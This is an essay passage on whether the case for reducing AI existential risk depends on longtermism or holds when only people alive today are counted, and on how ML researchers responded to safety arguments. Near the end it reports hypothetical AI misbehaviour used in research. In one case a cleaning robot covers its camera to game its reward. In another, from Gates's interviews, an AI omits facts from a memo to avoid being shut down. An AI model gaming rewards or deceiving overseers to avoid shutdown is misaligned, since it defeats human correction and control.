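On its own, this principle rules out very little. Neither saving one life for certain nor a 1% chance of saving 1,000 dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save somebody and the second is more likely to save many. But Tarsney observes that we normally care about a total that includes things we don't control. Someone choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at 65, and a donor may care about the total value of the world. When people are uncertain enough about the rest of the total, the option with the higher expected value dominates, as with the long shots and the Indus Valley.

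The amount of uncertainty needed grows as the probability of success falls and the payoff rises. Expected value reasoning is therefore required for ordinary risks but optional for sufficiently long shots. This result is attractive because it separates the two without anyone having to pick a threshold. But it may give the critic less than she wants, since she can decline a sufficiently long shot but can't call the longtermist irrational for taking it.

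### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

Judging whether reducing existential risk is such a long shot requires an estimate of how long its benefits will last. Tarsney builds a model for this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and compares two uses of $1 million. One is funding public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is raising the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

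Even if the money succeeds, later events may cancel its effect. Humanity could survive this millennium and destroy itself in the next. Or it could die out, and another intelligent species could take its place, so that saving humanity would have made less difference than it seemed. Tarsney gives such events a constant yearly rate, *r*. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ, and the expected benefit is

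*p* × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled) × *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival that $1 million buys, and the integral adds up the value of every year from about 3022 onward. He deliberately chooses values that make things hard for the longtermist.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | All human labour for 1,000 years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point |
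| Value on Earth | 6 billion healthy years per year | About the same as today |
| Value per settled star | 300 million healthy years per year | People living on Earth-like planets |
| Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light | Probably feasible for space probes |
| Last year that counts | 500 million years from now on Earth, 10¹⁴ in space | Earth becomes too hot; the last stars burn out |

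If humanity never leaves Earth, the money adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion, or 0.00012, healthy years for every year that its effect lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, the effect must last about 83 million years on average. Few people would be confident of that. If humanity spreads through space, the number of stars it can use grows with the cube of time, so the effect has to last only about 7,400 years.

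Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about which of these futures is right, and the result favours the longtermist. He gives space settlement a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a civilisation so stable that cancelling events come less than once in a million years. These two probabilities are enough to make reducing existential risk 47 times as good as public health. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that future people surround stars with computers running happy minds, and a small chance of faster travel, the ratio rises to about 160 billion.

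The argument now looks much more like the mugging. The ratio of 47 depends on a future with a probability of one in a million, and in that future the money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ probability of making a difference. The combined probability is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, 5,000 times smaller than Pascal's credence in the mugger. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that some of the most favourable assumptions might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this overconfident but accepted that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

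To measure how Pascalian a choice is, he suggests trimming the best and worst outcomes, as in Tail Discounting, and seeing how much probability must be removed before the ranking changes. Trimming 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to put public health ahead on pessimistic assumptions, while it might take 10⁻⁸ or more on optimistic ones. He thinks we are probably uncertain enough about the rest of the universe for his own standard, stochastic dominance, to require the longtermist option when it has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

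Much of this depends on *p*, which Tarsney set very low on purpose. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, half a million times Tarsney's figure. If that gain carries through to the start of Tarsney's far future, then even if humanity never leaves Earth, the money adds 60 healthy years of life for each year its effect lasts, and it matches public health spending if the effect lasts 167 years. This result doesn't depend on settling other galaxies or on tiny credences. Whether the longtermist case needs fanaticism therefore depends partly on what AI safety work achieves, which decision theory can't answer.

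### Thorstad's attack on the size of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning for the sake of argument but questions whether the future is worth so much. He starts from the point that a species in great danger is unlikely to have a long future. He first made this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it further in *High risk, low reward*.

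In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up gives an expected value for the future of

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, this is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4*v*, or four centuries' worth.

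Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by 0.02. Survival secures this century's value and an expected 4*v* after it, so the gain is

0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*

In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, whatever the initial risk. If the risk were 2%, cutting it by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.002, but the future would be worth ten times as much, so the gain would again be 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value.

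That is still a great deal. With 11 billion people living for 80 years each, a century contains about 14 billion lives, so 0.1*v* is 1.4 billion. But compare the two charities again. At a risk of 20%, preventing extinction this century secures about 69 billion lives in expectation, and $10,000 for AI safety is worth

10⁻¹⁰ × 69 billion = 6.9 lives

against 2.5 for bednets. If the risk were 50% in every century, the figure would be 2.75, practically a tie. The case for AI safety may survive, but its advantage has fallen from trillions to less than three, and a modest error in the estimate of what the money achieves would reverse it.

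Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, the value of each century grows as the square of the number of centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20%, but about 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%, so people who think the risk is low have the most reason to expect astronomical value from reducing it. In another, we cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever, which at a risk of 20% is still worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

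He makes the same criticism of other writers' calculations. According to a *Summary* of his *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, leading models leave out morally relevant quantities and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk. For instance, Bostrom's cautious estimate assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. To have even a one-in-two chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk of about 1 in 14 million per century.

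### Could the danger be temporary?

A good longtermist reply is that the risk may be high now and much lower later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical stakes, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk extremely low. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

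| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The length of the danger matters because surviving one dangerous century achieves little if 49 more follow. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, but a long life ahead if she survives, should do a lot to get through it. If the same daily risk lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the time she had left.

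Thorstad is unconvinced by the reasons for expecting a sharp fall in risk. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details of how this would make it so much safer. Greater unity among nations would help, since a world government would protect everyone, not just one country's citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could give them at most about twenty times as much reason to act. Space settlement would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord thinks these account for very little of the danger. An AI that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a colony on Mars too.

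The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but he objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the risk. The risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology, and safety research can create dangers of its own. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also direct one towards it. Countries also tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone else.

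These are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall a thousandfold, but they don't rule it out. A longtermist who gives a 1% probability to the most favourable case in the table, two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, can add 1.6*v* to the value of a 10% cut, which is sixteen times what the cut is worth if the risk never falls. A 1% probability is not Pascalian in the sense of being minute, but it may be in the critics' other sense, because nobody has much evidence for choosing 1% over 0.01%.

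Thorstad also leaves out the argument that matters most for AI, saying that the issues are too complicated for one paper. Bostrom and others have suggested that a very capable AI under human control could end the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority to manage every other threat. If the suggestion is right, making AI safe would remove one danger and reduce later ones, and the astronomical stakes would return. But a longtermist who relies on this argument has to believe both that AI could end humanity this century and that, if people get it right, it would be reliable enough to protect humanity for thousands of centuries afterwards.

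## Can the case for reducing AI risk rest on people alive today?

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda advises people who introduce others to effective altruism (EA) to avoid arguing about the size of the future by leaving it out of their pitch. Nanda is a machine learning researcher who works full-time on AI safety. He doesn't really identify as a longtermist, and gives people alive now more weight than people in the distant future, but he thinks this makes no important difference to what he should do. He argues that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, that is reason enough to work on reducing the risk. He estimates the chance at 10% to 20%.

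Nanda calls this a "really weird" belief and thinks newcomers are right to doubt it, so he wants the argument to have as few steps as possible. Each extra premise is another one the listener may reject. One reader replied that he had left out a necessary step, because a problem can be enormous without anyone having a good plan for reducing it, and people in the field disagree about whether most safety research helps at all. Nanda conceded the point. His argument therefore needs two premises, that there is a real chance of catastrophe and that people have some ability to lower it.

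The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case that spring in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (Alexander, 2022). He complains that discussions of AI risk often begin by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He cites a forecast that AI able to transform the world had a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. He can therefore warn anyone under about 50 that badly designed AI "might kill you and everyone you know", which sounds alarming without any philosophy. Even Barak, who rejects longtermism, expects most people to support action against a real chance of near-term destruction.

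Alexander admits that counting only people alive today can give a different answer from counting future generations too. Suppose one could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option does as much good for the living as preventing 100 million deaths. A longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. But Alexander thinks such choices rarely come up, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain.

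### A stake that cannot grow

Consider again the 10,000 people whose careers lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Each has a one-in-a-million share of the effect, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that share is worth

8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

Saving as many people with bednets, at $4,000 per life, would cost $32 million. Few people will ever give away that much, so a career in AI safety can look very good even if we count only people alive today.

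A calculation that counts only people alive today is much less like Pascal's mugging. The mugger wins by naming a bigger reward whenever his victim doubts him, but here the reward can't exceed eight billion lives. If the chance of saving them all were 10⁻¹⁶, the credence Pascal gives the mugger, the expected benefit would be less than a millionth of one life. Someone who rejects fanaticism can accept the argument, and so can someone who puts a ceiling on value, provided the ceiling is no lower than the value of saving everyone alive today.

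The argument can also fail, which is a point in its favour. With 10²⁴ future lives, almost any reduction in risk was enough for AI safety to match bednets. Counting only the living, $100 must lower the risk by

0.025 ÷ 8 billion = about 3 × 10⁻¹²

To save as many living people as bednets do, spending on AI safety would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 32,000 for every $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately conservative estimate is 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion, which means bednets would save about three times as many living people.

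Counting only people alive today limits the stakes, which answers Pineau's objection but not Richards's question about where the probabilities come from. Karnofsky acknowledges that his own view depends heavily on those probabilities. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, he says he supports work to reduce the risks mostly because he thinks they are very big and very neglected, and that he would be less convinced if they were very small.

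Self-interest is not enough to support the argument, although Alexander's phrase "you and everyone you know" can also suggest that it is. The researcher with a one-in-a-million effect raises her own chance of survival by one in a million, which she could probably match by driving a little less. If she were selfish, she would spend the time on something she enjoyed more. The argument still depends on caring about eight billion strangers, or on a government that can make everyone contribute to a protection they all share.

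### Is it better than the best charity?

In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland tested the claim that AI safety would be a priority even if future people didn't count. He noticed that its supporters reached the same conclusion whether or not they cared about future generations, which seemed suspiciously convenient. He also noticed that they had seldom compared their favourite causes with other uses of the money. He therefore roughly estimated the cost of saving one living person, or of doing as much good in another way.

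For AI, he took an older estimate that another $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%, and assumed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years. He read the 1% as a share of the total risk, which he put at 10%. The cost per life is then

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × 10%) = $375

Lifland estimated the cost of saving a life at $4,500 for global health charities and the equivalent for animal welfare at about $450, though the second figure depends on how one weighs animal suffering against human lives. AI safety is about twelve times as good as bednets on this estimate, but Lifland did not trust such numbers to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred. For pandemics, for example, a published estimate presented as conservative implied about $104,000 per life, while Lifland settled on $1,000. He concluded that reducing existential risk is roughly as good as the best alternatives,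 and that making it a strong priority may require caring about future people.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
| Break-even with bednets | 1 in 32,000 | $4,000 |
| 10,000 careers at $5 million each | 1 in 5,000 | $625 |
| Lifland | 1 in 3,000 | $375 |

The highest of these estimates is about 33 times the lowest, and the break-even point lies between them. That difference hardly matters to a longtermist when AI safety is ahead by trillions, but here it determines which charity is better.

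Alexander had argued that nobody would ask for $30 million to reduce the chance of apocalypse by one in a million, because that much money could surely do better. Lifland doubted this. At that rate, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion, and a proposed fund for this purpose hoped to pay between $100 million and $1 billion. The worst rate it would have accepted was only three times better than the one Alexander dismissed. Returns may also fall as spending grows. Another participant in the discussion guessed that after tens of billions of dollars had been spent, each further dollar might achieve a tenth or a hundredth as much as one from the first billion.

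One commenter objected that ordinary people don't choose causes this way. Given a choice between saving their families from death and giving chickens bigger cages, they won't stop to calculate. That is true, and it's a good reason to expect Nanda's pitch to persuade some people. But it doesn't help a donor decide where $10,000 will do the most good.

But on Kosonen's figures, counting everyone who will live over the next two centuries is enough for her to prefer AI safety, even if she does not believe in a vast future. Many people who have never heard of longtermism care about their great-grandchildren.

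### What should a government pay?

Money that a government doesn't spend on AI safety would seldom go to bednets instead. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. An agency estimates how much people will pay to lower their own risk of death, often by observing how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If people will pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, then 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $7 million is the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses.

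Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. An average American's chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

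They then propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, they think, lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five-ninths of the world's people would die in it, each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

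The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a modest-sounding judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The total is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because at most $10 billion of it is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for pandemic precautions such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, which would be worth having even if nothing worse than COVID-19 ever happened.

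By their method, $10 billion spent on AI alone would pass the test if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To save as many lives as the same amount spent on bednets, it would have to lower that chance by 1 in 2,000. The American test is easier to pass because it values each American life at $7 million, while a bednet charity can save a child elsewhere for $4,000. Lifland therefore thought this argument was sound for governments but of little use to donors who can give anywhere in the world.

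Shulman and Thornley prefer their argument partly because it limits how much a government should sacrifice to reduce risk. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots". If losing all future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay scientists to abandon any research that carries even a tiny existential risk. Voters would not put up with this for long. A critic of their paper answered that one needn't be a strict longtermist to find it especially terrible for a generation to end humanity. That may be right, but a government would still have to persuade voters to fund policies based on that belief.

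The two arguments also support different projects. An underground refuge that kept a few thousand people alive would be immensely valuable to a longtermist, because the survivors could rebuild, but nearly worthless to the billions left outside. Nanda likewise says he doesn't care very much whether a disaster kills everyone or almost everyone.

### Jones's $100,000

The economist Charles Jones put the selfish case for spending in its simplest form. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of $10 million per life. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person should then be willing to pay

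1% × $10 million = $100,000

which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain, so Jones builds a model to estimate what partial protection is worth. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varies the inputs in ten million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them.

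These percentages do not fit Jones's own value of life. Ten years at 15.8% comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and a reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth only

0.33% × $10 million = $33,000

The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes the benefit look about ten times too large. If the units matched, the assumptions of the main case would not justify any spending.

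This doesn't show that AI safety is a bad investment, because those assumptions are pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's American GDP, to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main case, the same sum would lower it by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. Neither figure comes from data on AI safety work, and the choice between them largely determines whether the spending is worthwhile.

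The size of the risk matters too. In the draft's results, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for 2050 was below 0.1% and the AI experts' was above 1%. An argument that leaves out the far future no longer has an enormous stake to make up for a low probability, so the dispute over how reliable such estimates are matters more.

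In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admires the paper's boldness but notes that in the pandemic people knew what was killing them and what staying at home would cost. With AI, it is less clear what a government would get for its money. Many proposed safety measures would also change how fast companies develop AI, so one can't treat spending on safety as if it affected nothing else.

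### What living people gain from speed

That matters because living people also have much to gain from AI. William MacAskill, replying to Alexander's essay, warned that an appeal to personal survival might backfire. People who learn how powerful AI could become may decide that the chance of a much longer and richer life outweighs the risk, and start urging companies to go faster. He compared this to telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may then give up beef and eat more chicken, which is worse for animals.

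Jones had already studied the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to use it. Society should stop using AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. Americans now value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This ratio is 10 ÷ 1 = 10 if the risk is 1%, so they should start using AI, but 10 ÷ 2 = 5 if the risk is 2%, so they should never start.

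How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Total risk of extinction | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 33% | 55-fold |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 4% | 57% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 2% | 27% |

Most people would probably refuse a one-in-three chance of death for any amount of money, which suggests the lower rows are nearer the truth. The acceptable risk is higher if AI lengthens lives, because an extra decade of health may be worth as much as the one before, whereas a third car adds little to a comfortable life. According to SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, Jones found that if AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to "25 percent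 or even more".

The model leaves out some reasons for patience. Houlden's (2024) extension, also called *The AI Dilemma*, lets society pause AI while it works on safety and keep growing by other means, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. But Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

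Bostrom has now worked through the problem for existing people alone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, he says, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die of something. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

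(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better, and Bostrom derives a formula for how long to wait. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is immediately if the starting risk is 5%, after eight months if it is 20%, and after about nine years if it is 50%. Whenever waiting is better, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that more people would die of other causes during another year's delay than the extra safety would save.

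That threshold is probably too high for short delays. In the model, 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die every year, which gives them 40 years of remaining life. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year. At that rate, less than a third as many people would die during a year's delay, and under the same formula people would wait until the risk fell to about 6%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the right threshold for a long delay is somewhere in between.

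In Bostrom's models, people who care less about distant years should usually wait longer, as should those who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. People should launch sooner if life would be much better afterwards. Bostrom also thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they can study a finished system. In his models, the best course is therefore often to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely, though he says the models alone don't support any particular policy.

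An average also hides conflicts between people. Someone dying of heart disease has much to gain from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. One critic complained that if the 97% were the share of people killed, instead of the chance that everyone dies, the simple model would justify killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom answered that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

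Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the view that only existing people matter is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible one. The choice of view greatly affects how long one should wait to develop superintelligence. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the people now alive, about as many as die in 15 months. If one also counts the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's cautious 2013 estimate, the same reduction saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, about as many as would die in 1.6 million years at the present rate.

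## Did leaving out the far future change researchers' minds?

No published study has tested this directly. A proper test would give one group of machine learning researchers a case for AI safety that appeals to future generations, give another group the same case without that appeal, and compare how far their views moved. Researchers' opinions about AI have changed a good deal since 2022, but surveys and interviews suggest that arguments about the value of the far future had seldom put the sceptics off.

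Researchers have also heard two near-term arguments for AI safety. One is that AI may kill people alive today, which they can accept only if they believe such a disaster is reasonably likely. The other is that present systems have technical faults that will matter more as the systems improve, and they can agree with this without having any view about extinction.

### Safety as an engineering problem

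The technical framing caught on first. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues describe accidents an office-cleaning robot might cause. It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning, or bring habits from a factory floor into an office where they are dangerous. Nobody can check everything it does, so it also has to learn from occasional feedback. Each accident illustrates a problem researchers can study with existing software. Amodei and colleagues mention fears about superintelligence, but say that nobody needs such extreme scenarios to discuss accidents and that including them can make the discussion speculative.

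Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues took a similar approach in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They want researchers to make AI systems withstand attacks and unusual events, detect when systems behave dangerously, steer them towards the right goals, and protect the institutions around them from threats such as hackers. Researchers can often measure progress on these problems, which Barak had complained nobody can do for existential risk. For example, they can report that a new method stops 90% of attacks where the old one stopped 70%.

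In AI Impacts' surveys, the share of researchers who thought society should give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, in a survey that closed before ChatGPT was released. The technical framing may well have helped, but deep learning had also improved enormously, and researchers had themselves found how easily a slightly altered image could fool a neural network. Researchers could also support safety research without believing in existential risk, because AI Impacts' definition included work on making AI systems easier to interpret.

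### One sentence about extinction

Hendrycks went on to run the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Signatories had to say that extinction was a real danger, which readers of *Concrete Problems* had never had to do, but they didn't have to say anything about future generations. The organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up the discussion.

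Hundreds of AI researchers and other well-known people signed, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Hinton and Bengio were among them, but LeCun was not. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, also signed, as did the heads of three of the main AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic.

The statement could attract so many people partly because it gives no reasons. A longtermist could sign it out of concern for 10²⁴ future lives, and someone else out of concern for their own children. The signatures therefore don't show who had changed their mind, or why. Russell, for example, had already been publishing warnings since 2014.

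### What researchers liked to read

Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022) came closer to testing different presentations in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They gave eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had recently published at three leading conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

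The researchers preferred *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. They ranked the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why it could be hard to give advanced systems the right goals. Effective altruists tend to admire both. In their written comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who work on AI. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and any emphasis on fear or existential risk.

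These complaints count almost as much against the case based on people alive today as against the longtermist one, since both are about existential risk. But researchers may have objected less to the ideas than to how they were presented and who presented them. Steinhardt's posts contrast an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about much more advanced systems. He argues that most machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach. Researchers were apparently willing to hear this from a colleague who used examples from their own field.

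The study was a small pilot, and the differences at the top were slight. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece on a seven-point scale, and Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7, compared with 5.4 for the runner-up. One reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The researchers knew who had written each piece, so nobody can tell how much the author's name affected the ratings. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order, and someone who reads Carlsmith's talk early may judge the rest differently.

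Gates and Burns measured whether researchers liked the material, not whether it changed their estimate of the danger. Another reader noticed that some of the more popular pieces put less emphasis on existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions might lead people to work on problems with little connection to it. None of the eight pieces argues mainly from the size of the future, so the study can't show how researchers would have reacted to one that did.

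### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates had already interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates put two arguments to them, each about an imaginary AI that runs a company.

Gates asked whether each of two arguments showed that highly intelligent systems would be dangerous. Neither argument involves future generations or a tiny probability. In the first, an owner tells an AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but people don't know how to turn human values into mathematics, so the AI may pursue something its designers didn't intend. In the second, humans have to approve an AI's plans from a one-page memo. The AI learns that they shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out.

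| What Gates recorded | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Accepted at some point that AI may not do what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous | 55 of 95 |
| Accepted at some point that AI will try to avoid being shut down, and that this is dangerous | 55 of 91 |
| Might be interested in working on the problem | 13 of 55 |
| Said five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 of 82 |
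| Said that it had led them to do something new at work | 12 of 82 |

Many people also rejected the arguments, sometimes after accepting them earlier in the same conversation. The project's website, *Interviews*, lists their common reasons. Some expected developers to solve the problem in their normal work or catch it in testing. Some said that humans don't share each other's goals either, or that an AI doesn't need to share ours perfectly. Others thought that nobody would give an AI an objective with such consequences, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven considered AI less dangerous than other large threats.

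None of these common objections is about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. Interviewees had little reason to raise that objection, because Gates never presented the calculation. Even without the far future in the argument, about half of them doubted it, for engineering reasons much like LeCun's.

Accepting the argument didn't make people noticeably keener to work on the problem either. Among researchers who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted that AI may not do what its designers intended said they would not work on the problem, compared with 69% of those who didn't accept it. Only about a dozen people were in the second group, because Gates tended not to ask sceptics whether they wanted to work on it. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities or the wrong skills, or would first need to see examples of the danger in current systems. None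 of the 13 who had sounded interested later reported doing anything new at work.

The follow-up results are hard to interpret. People who had accepted that argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%). Gates didn't ask which way participants' beliefs had moved, and had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

One transcript, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, shows how a person could accept the whole argument and still decline to act on it. The computational neuroscientist interviewed "completely" agreed that AI systems would fail to do what their designers intended, and thought the list of possible problems was very long. But the neuroscientist would work on preventing them only if convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk "in the next few years", or shown "huge evidence" that such systems were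 nearly here, and until then considered the work "something to get to eventually".

Gates could not provide that evidence in 2022, and replied that the danger probably wouldn't arrive within a couple of years, citing an estimate of about 2060. A case based on people alive today sounds much less urgent if the danger is nearly forty years away. The case became more persuasive as forecasts put the danger sooner, so it is hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of technical progress.

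Gates also doubted that only arguments mattered. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post from May 2022, Gates compared changing a researcher's mind to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are. Established researchers already have detailed views of the world that a new idea has to fit, so an argument that convinces a young effective altruist may not persuade them. Gates thought it helped to be friendly, to know the subject and to seem like a member of the same community.

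### An experiment with four readings

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, includes an experiment. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage assigned at random, and then rated the statements again.

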